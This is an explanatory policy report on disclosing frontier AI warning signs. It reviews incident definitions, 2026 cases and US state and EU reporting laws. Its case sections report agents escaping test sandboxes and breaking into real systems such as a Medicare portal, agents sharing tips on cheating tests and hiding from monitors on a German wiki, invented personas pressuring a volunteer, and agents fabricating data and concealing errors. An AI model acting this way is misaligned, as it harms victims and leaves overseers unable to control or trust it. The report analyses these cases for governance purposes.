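# Whether governments should inform the public about frontier AI warning signs

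## What counts as a warning sign and who learns of it first

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, such as agents that browse the web, write software and fill in forms with little supervision. A few companies develop these models and test them before and after release, sometimes with outside testers or government institutes. Testing or ordinary use occasionally reveals a warning sign, meaning evidence that a system could cause severe harm or nearly did. Warning signs usually surface inside a company or laboratory, so the public learns of them only if someone discloses them.

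Governments increasingly hold such evidence. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises to assess and manage the risks of their models. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) examines the clause on openness. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they withhold on those grounds with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Officials can therefore learn of a danger that the public doesn't know about, and they have to decide what to do with that knowledge.

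### Capability findings, incidents and near misses

Some warning signs are capability findings. These are test results showing that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has been harmed. For example, if testers build a replica of a hospital's computer network and a model breaks into it without help, they have learned of a risk that every hospital would want to know about.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists "capabilities of concern" separately from vulnerabilities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a government workshop. Its examples of such capabilities are advanced hacking and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Vulnerabilities are exploitable flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its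 safety rules). The distinction is useful for thinking about disclosure because the company that built a model can often fix a flaw in it, but a dangerous capability is harder to remove. Part of the remedy may lie with outsiders, such as hospitals, who can't strengthen their defences unless they are told about the capability.

Other warning signs are incidents, which are events in which an AI system's behaviour or misuse caused harm or crossed a boundary that someone had set for it. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, sketched two categories of incident for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", someone attacks the AI system, for example by stealing the model or poisoning its training data. In an "AI-induced incident", the harm comes from the AI system, through misuse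 or malfunction. One of their examples of misuse is a state that runs hacking operations through many accounts with an AI provider. The public has a more obvious interest in AI-induced incidents, but the theft of a frontier model could also matter to everyone because the thief acquires its dangerous capabilities.

Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an AI-induced incident requires harm, so it leaves out much that a worried official would want to know about, including near misses. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. For example, an engineer might find that a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which an AI agent runs during a test, had an open internet connection all week that the agent never used. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues for collecting reports of near misses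 because many of them together can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed once.

### Control incidents and "super intelligence"

The most careful official definitions so far come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published in October 2026. The NSA handles signals intelligence and the security of sensitive government systems, and CISA helps to defend civilian networks. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

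The US executive branch now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, whereas most AI developers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the order gives "super intelligence" the definition that federal law already uses for artificial intelligence. Giella (2026) quotes that definition in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, including a program that recommends films. The order applies to official documents other than statutes, and Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella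 found both terms on the websites of federal departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". A federal warning about an "SI incident" is therefore about an AI system, but not necessarily one that is smarter than people.

NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must serve to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight, and they may be implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys hidden text that an outsider planted on a web page (a prompt injection), the agencies count the action as instructed, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They define a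 control near miss as an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

An episode that Hoefer recounts fits the definition well. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Nobody had hacked the model. Unlike a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its data, a control incident originates with the AI system and need not involve hacking. The agencies mention unauthorised financial transactions and the unauthorised movement of physical machinery as examples.

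One event can fall under several headings. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that during the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Where nobody had directed a model to go outside its test, the escape was a control incident for the developer and the break-in was a cybersecurity incident for the victim. The break-in was also, in effect, a capability finding, because it showed that the model could hack a real organisation.

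The federal definitions leave both scope and severity unclear. In the press release announcing the guidance, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the guidance itself counts an uninstructed action whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A reader of the press release could conclude that an agent disabling its own monitoring inside a developer's network is not a control incident, though under the guidance it may well be one. The agencies also advise companies to score their incidents but leave severity scores to future work, so officials cannot use the definitions to decide which control incidents deserve the public's attention. Twenty half-finished visa forms did very little damage, but they are some evidence of what an agent may do when its practice environment fails, and the next live system it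 finds might be one that transfers money.

### From the tester to the public

The company that runs the model, or a tester it has invited in, usually learns of a problem first, but even they can miss it. Johnson reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened in the summer of 2026. He also reports testimony to Congress by Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. Painter said that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Sometimes the victim notices before the developer does, which is presumably why NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents.

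The affected party learns next. The owner of a breached system can check the logs, change passwords and look for damage better than anyone else can. The agencies' section on reporting lists three practices in order: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. A capability finding fits this sequence less well, because it has no victim yet and its potential victims may include everybody who runs a certain kind of software. The developer or tester may therefore go straight to a government.

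The company then often reports the finding confidentially, to a government body that may not, or need not, pass it to the public. A government that wants early and frank reports can offer a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a report against the reporter, within stated limits. It also has to settle who should report, and to whom. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. A firm that builds a product on another firm's model may not know which of them should report.

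Besides the government and the general public, warnings can go to people who can protect themselves or fix something, such as rival AI developers with the same weakness, makers of vulnerable software, hospitals and banks. FMF runs a channel of this sort for safety-relevant information, separate from mandatory reporting to authorities. Software security has a long-standing practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it and publishes once the flaw is fixed or a set deadline passes.

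Public disclosure, the last step, makes a finding available to anyone, in full or in part. A finding can become public without passing through every earlier stage. The company may publish it, as Anthropic did with the visa forms after reporting them to the government, or a victim may complain to a newspaper. When government testers make the finding, the government learns of it first, and there may be no outside company eager to announce it.

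### Which delay?

Complaints that someone "sat on" a finding tend to conflate the delays between when an incident occurs, when it is detected, when others are notified and when it is published. Notification can happen more than once if the victim and the government are told separately.

In another episode from Hoefer's account, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, the department learned of it in early October, and the press had reported it by 9 October. The police objected to a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident, but nearly all of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. A law requiring companies to report within days of discovery would therefore have changed very little, whereas better monitoring might have changed a lot. If Anthropic had detected the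 tip in July and kept quiet until October, the dates of the incident and the notification would be the same, but the fault would be withholding the information rather than failing to detect it. If a government has known of an incident for months and the public has not, the company may have done everything the law required.

The point of detection is also a little unclear. An odd entry in a log becomes a finding only once somebody has worked out what it means, and FMF warns against reporting timelines too short for thorough analysis. FMF is an industry body with an interest in longer deadlines, but the difficulty is real. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House demanded that developers "immediately" disclose incidents involving their models. That could mean after the first alert or after the investigation ends, and the two may be weeks apart.

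Companies can warn governments about a capability before it exists. Belfield proposes that, before training begins, companies share the level of capability they expect a model to reach and whether it will approach a risk threshold. Governments would then have time to prepare their cyber defences and police. A forecast is weaker evidence than a test result, and a government that repeated it to the public would have to explain that.

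### The decisions inside "telling the public"

People who argue over whether a government should inform the public are often arguing about different decisions. One is whether to publish anything at all. The main reason to hesitate is that some true information is dangerous to spread, a risk known as an information hazard. But a government that withholds a finding can still publish its rules for secrecy and admit that it is withholding something. Public knowledge of this kind is called second-order publicity.

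How much to disclose is a separate decision. The public can be told that a finding exists and how serious it is, without the details that would help someone exploit it. Belfield describes a model for this in data-centre security, where a company could state publicly whether it considers its protection sufficient to meet its commitments, but share its security level and specific measures only with trusted actors. People can disagree about "disclosure" because one has in mind a short notice of this kind and another a full technical report.

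An agency usually has several options for when to inform the public. It can publish at once, after a repair, on a fixed date, or in stages, with a notice in the first week and the details a year later.

The remaining question is who makes these decisions. Under the Seoul commitments, the company is the first to judge whether openness would do disproportionate harm, and it is not neutral about its own commercial secrets. Officials have interests too. In the visa case, the affected party was a government department, and a department in that position may care about embarrassment as well as safety. An independent reviewer would avoid some of these conflicts of interest, but more people would then know about the warning sign.

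These decisions also involve two duties that the word "disclosure" tends to merge: the report a company may owe its government and the warning a government may owe its citizens. Most reporting laws deal only with the company's duty. FMF likewise describes incident reporting as a one-way flow of information, typically from industry to an authority, with regulators and oversight bodies as the key actors. The White House's call for immediate disclosure led to a similar arrangement. By Hoefer's account, its task force had within days put a senior Department of War official in charge of designing a process for companies to flag incidents to federal officials. The October guidance includes a practice on sharing information publicly, but the guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses the organisations that train and test AI agents.

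## Who was told, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026 the public learned of a series of incidents in which AI agents had entered computer systems, or contacted people, that their operators never meant them to reach. Most happened while companies were training or testing models, where outsiders can't watch. One victim announced a break-in before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, and independent researchers exposed another case that OpenAI had kept quiet. Anthropic searched for incidents of its own and published what it found. The best-documented case is a breach in Australia, because the government there later put its own emails and text messages before parliament.

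### The Medicare breach

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of correspondence that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled on 23 November after a senator asked for it. The AI Incident Database lists the breach under 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

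OpenAI missed the breach when it happened. Its security team later reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented the incident by 12 August. The company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days later.

At 2.42 in the morning, OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia at an address where members of the public can send cybersecurity tip-offs. Nobody at the agency noticed the email that day. The team described a "security vulnerability" and wrote that a model had read parts of a portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. The team had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or personal information, and it offered to brief the agency's security staff.

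The government was responsible for the delay after the email arrived. A cybersecurity team found the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, the team began checking whether the flaw was real, and repair work started. The agency's head of information security gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived, around 19 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

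The announcement came 97 days after the agent got in. OpenAI accounts for the first 83 days. For up to 54 of them it hadn't found the breach, and for at least 29 it had found the breach but hadn't told the victim. The government accounts for the last 14 days, which is about a seventh of the total but about a third of the 43 days between OpenAI's internal record and the announcement.

The government took about two weeks to go from receiving the email to making the announcement. The email went unread for a day and a half. The agency then took about four days to confirm the flaw and another four to tell the senior offices, and the announcement came about five days after that. The time spent on checking and repair is the easiest to defend, because an earlier announcement could have pointed attackers to a vulnerable government server. The delay in telling the senior offices is harder to defend,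 because the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute were among the last to know, though they were presumably best placed to see that this was more than an ordinary software flaw.

OpenAI's choice of channel probably made this worse. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs, which mostly receives reports that somebody could break in, to report that its own agent already had. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notification "unacceptable" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His criticism was fair, but Services Australia could still have phoned the cyber coordinator on the Friday afternoon.

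The correspondence also shows that Australian government staffers worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They had some reason to, because OpenAI published six other incidents that same week. A company that reports an incident to a government can still publish it at any time, so officials who want to control the timing have to agree on a date with the company or announce quickly. This worry may even have led the Australian government to announce the breach earlier than planned.

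Albanese gave the public few details on 24 September. He named the company and the affected website, and he said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He also announced a taskforce to investigate the breach, review AI-related cyber incidents and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The dates that show the government's own delay became public two months later, in the tabled papers.

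OpenAI apologised on 29 September. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) describes the company as conceding that it had bungled its response. *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that the company would set up an Australian task force to ward off future attacks. OpenAI also agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee on AI (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). Kwon apologised again there in early October and set out new internal measures against rogue agents, according to *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White).

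### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, knew that somebody had broken into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own models had done it. In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking abilities, with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and from about 10 July they broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates that follow. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July, and investigators linked that activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement and made it public on 21 July.

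So OpenAI took nine or ten days to discover the break-in and about one more to disclose it. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face informed it several weeks later, but OpenAI publicly admitted the break-in only eleven days after it began. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI noticed after a week.

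OpenAI's quick admission is weak evidence of how it would handle a breach that nobody else had noticed. Hugging Face had already gone public and had strong reason to look for whoever was responsible, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its part secret for long even if it had wanted to.

OpenAI also had earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent posting to a message board that agents had improvised on shared infrastructure, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. At the start of July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident, closed some of the gaps and told the maker of the affected software about a flaw. Testing then resumed. The people in charge of that response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. Under the definition that US agencies adopted in October, the May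 events already look like a control incident. Somebody at OpenAI saw the behaviour about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody there understood it until 19 or 20 July, so the date of detection depends on whether detection requires understanding.

The public learned what had happened in stages. OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July, described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published a full technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published their own report on how the agents behaved.

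OpenAI had set the terms of that outside investigation. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood had a few days at OpenAI's offices and could examine roughly the week around the breach. The terms excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation. David Krueger, who works on AI at the University of Montreal, said that groups like METR have to weigh how hard to press AI companies because they need the companies' goodwill to keep their access.

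METR and Redwood's report was still useful, because without it the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its own models. But there was at least one other incident, and an investigation with a one-week window could hardly have found it.

### The German wiki and OpenAI's reporting framework

For roughly two months, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a German wiki about programming, as a private message board. They swapped tips on cheating in their tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts in total, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

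OpenAI did not announce this. A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published a report on Friday 4 September. Reuters broke the news, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. The researchers had noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, which suggests that somebody at the company had found out and stopped it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and it didn't say when it had learned of the incident.

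After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said that the company refused to answer. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. If the report arrived in July or August, the Commission knew about the incident and kept it confidential until journalists asked. If OpenAI filed it over the weekend of the news story, the Commission found out about as late as everyone else.

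Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company's defence that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for what to report when misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, shows up in training, testing or use. This defence has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents talking to each other fits neither category very well. But a company can answer a direct question from a member of Congress without an industry standard.

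OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September and disclosed six more incidents with it. Wheatley reports that they included agents fabricating data, putting files online without authority, and concealing errors from the people in charge of them. All six had occurred within the previous six months, while the systems were still under development. OpenAI said decisions about how AI advances should rest on evidence that people outside the leading companies can examine.

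Reporting under the framework is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, had told Nolan beforehand that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that legislators should widen the existing transparency laws instead. The Medicare breach shows how a company's own publication schedule can leave a gap. OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days before it published the framework, but the public heard of the breach only from Albanese on 24 September. The delay may have been right, because Services Australia had only just confirmed the flaw and coordinated disclosure gives the victim time for repairs. But people who read OpenAI's six cases on 16 September would not have known that the company knew of a more serious one.

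### Anthropic's reviews

OpenAI's admission of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests, starting on 23 July, for cases where a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April.

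In each incident Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. One model got into a company's database and obtained several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. They would probably never have known if Anthropic hadn't looked, which it did because OpenAI had published.

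Irregular also tested models for other companies. Two days after Anthropic contacted it, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website in a similar test. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 4 August. Meta and Google later made similar admissions. The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies. Within about two months of the first admission, four leading developers had admitted similar incidents.

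Because Anthropic moved quickly, its July search missed a set of transcripts. It found them in August while collecting records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. It disclosed the fourth incident in September, about eight months after it happened.

The company also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to model failures, on the grounds that the models believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real. It was most worried about the model that published the malicious package. Anthropic blamed the mistake partly on its wish to disclose quickly, and wrote that it should not have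 made such strong claims about the models' beliefs. A slower first report would have been more accurate, but the affected organisations, or at least the public, would have waited another month or more for it. Publishing early seems better here, provided that the company later corrects the record.

The outside investigation of these incidents is broader than the one at OpenAI. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic still chose its investigator and negotiated the terms, so Krueger's worry applies here too, though less strongly.

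Anthropic itself published the visa forms case described earlier. The press reported the false tip to the Philadelphia police, also described earlier, within days of the police learning about the case.

### When the tester is a government

The UK case is the only one here in which a government body knew first. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government organisation that tests frontier models, often with the developers' safety filters switched off. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent had been trying to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour.

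AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and an OpenAI model took two. In the worst sequence, the agent invented several people and used them to press a real volunteer to approve its code. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

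The institute briefed other authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, on the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It told OpenAI on 3 August. It also told GitHub before publishing, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. The report came out on 4 August, a week after the alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged the case later that month alongside the company's own.

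AISI said it published the report so that others could learn from what had happened. The content seems to support this, since much of the report concerns AISI's own mistakes. It had misconfigured some tasks so that the agent wrongly concluded it had to go outside the test to succeed. It had no monitoring in place while the test ran, and it had kept allowing open internet access without revisiting that decision as models improved.

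AISI had an easier job than Services Australia, so the fact that it took a week rather than a fortnight doesn't by itself show that the British were more open. AISI held the logs itself, while Services Australia had to start from a stranger's email. AISI could also end the danger by switching off its own machines, and it had no unpatched public server to protect. It may also have expected the story to get out, because the agent had left messages in public and real people had argued with personas it had invented. Still, the UK case shows that a government can publish an embarrassing finding of its own within a week, after warning the affected parties.

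### The intervals compared

Each delay in the table runs from the event, or from when the developer or tester detected it. Several figures are bounds because the companies gave the month but not the day.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to telling those affected | Detection to publication | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days | Australia's prime minister |
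| Hugging Face | About 9 days | 2 days at most | 2 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Weeks, by employees' accounts | Independent researchers and Reuters |
| Anthropic's first three | Up to about 3 months | 3 days | 6 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth | About 7 months | Weeks at most | Weeks | Anthropic |
| Philadelphia police tip | About 2 months | Under 3 weeks | Under 3 weeks | Reported in the press by 9 October |
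| UK government tests | Up to 3 days | Under 7 days | 7 days | AISI |

In most rows, the longest wait comes before the company notices the incident. The time from detection to publication depends much more on people's choices. Anthropic took six days to publish three incidents, while OpenAI's breach of Medicare took at least 43 days to become public, and OpenAI was responsible for the first 29. Telling the victim also took OpenAI about ten times as long, which seems hard to explain even if one government portal is harder to investigate than three companies.

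The outsiders who found something themselves all had records they could check. Hugging Face could see its own servers, the Nightingale researchers had a public edit history, and AISI was running the test. Everyone else depended on the developer or the firm that ran its tests. Services Australia holds sensitive national data and has a 24-hour security centre, but it learned of the June breach from OpenAI's email in September. Albanese could tell the public only because OpenAI had chosen to tell his government.

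The table includes only incidents that became public, so it can't show how often companies keep quiet. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not said how many times in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorised container, or whether it had told any government body, affected party or the public about those events. Anthropic had been the quickest of the companies to publish incidents that nobody else had noticed, but even its record can't be checked against a total number of incidents.

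## What reporting laws require and what they let the public see

California and the EU already had laws on reporting AI incidents in the summer of 2026, but the public learned of none of that summer's incidents through them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research institute GovAI, treats this as a sign of important gaps in the rules. The public learned nothing through these laws partly because legislators set a very high bar for a reportable incident and wrote the laws mainly to inform officials, who can keep the reports confidential.

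### Three state laws from one template

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

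A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

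A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute materially by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

So only the last of the four forms can cover a warning sign before anyone gets hurt. A capability finding isn't reportable as an incident. If testers discover that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, a large developer has to assess that risk but doesn't have to file an incident report.

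Within 15 days of discovering an incident, the developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only state the date, why the incident qualifies, what happened in short and plain terms, and whether the model was being used internally.

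The public has no right to see the incident reports that developers file under SB 53, because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such limits, and they explained that releasing the reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold some reports temporarily, such as a description of a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed yet, but it doesn't justify letting officials withhold every report forever, which the exemption allows because it has no end date. The legislators also wrote in the law's preamble that both the public and the government should get "timely and accurate information".

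The public may instead get a yearly summary. Starting in 2027, the office must report "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents to the legislature and the governor. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because so few companies train frontier models, readers could often guess which one a summary described, so the office may end up publishing little more than a count. Even a count could falsely reassure readers who don't know how the law defines an incident. The first report could truthfully show none for 2026, because that summer's breaches apparently fell outside the definition.

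New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a shared template, and all three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois had enacted its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by July. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

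The states' rules on incidents differ most in their deadlines. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting from reasonable belief. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, but the statute doesn't define "discovering", so a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended. Under New York's wording, a regulator could argue that OpenAI's staff knew enough in May, when they saw the agents' message board, provided that the behaviour counted as an incident.

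The public will wait longer for information in New York and Illinois than in California. In New York, developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, they report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both states exempt the reports from their freedom of information laws. New York's first annual summary comes in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029, so people in Illinois could wait two years for an anonymised mention of an event in January 2027.

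New York's law allows the new office to consider additional "publication requirements", and gives information from after a critical safety incident as an example. Officials could therefore require companies to publish something about incidents without new legislation. California and Illinois have no clear equivalent.

All three states also let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, once the state has approved it. In New York, developers who choose this option must still send the state a copy of each report. California does not require the federal standard to include any report to the state, so if the federal government builds a serious reporting system, California officials could know less than they do now.

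### What companies must publish directly

Most of the information the public gets under these laws comes from the companies. Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they respond to incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks like these.

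When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and what part outside evaluators played. This report is the main legal route by which capability findings reach the public. If tests show that a new model gives expert help with biological weapons, the developer must summarise that result by the day of release.

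These reports are tied to deployment, which means making a model available to a third party for use. For models in internal use, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Officials could therefore know for months that a model inside a laboratory was dangerous, and the public might never find out if the company didn't release it. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that American states have begun to regulate training but still tie the core disclosure duties to deployment.

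This arrangement makes some sense if the danger comes from customers misusing a product, but less for control incidents. The people at Hugging Face weren't using the unreleased model that broke into their servers, and no transparency report about that model was due at the time of the break-in.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those same concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why, so readers can at least see that something is missing. Incident reports lack this safeguard, because a state office that receives one need not tell anyone outside government that it exists until the annual summary.

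From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted. These audits could reveal that a company ignores its own safety framework, but auditors are not required to investigate particular incidents.

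The penalties are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company in that category. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This prohibition may matter more, since a company that had published a reassuring risk assessment could violate it by not disclosing evidence against the assessment.

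### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for models and for the systems that people build with them. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities as appropriate. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

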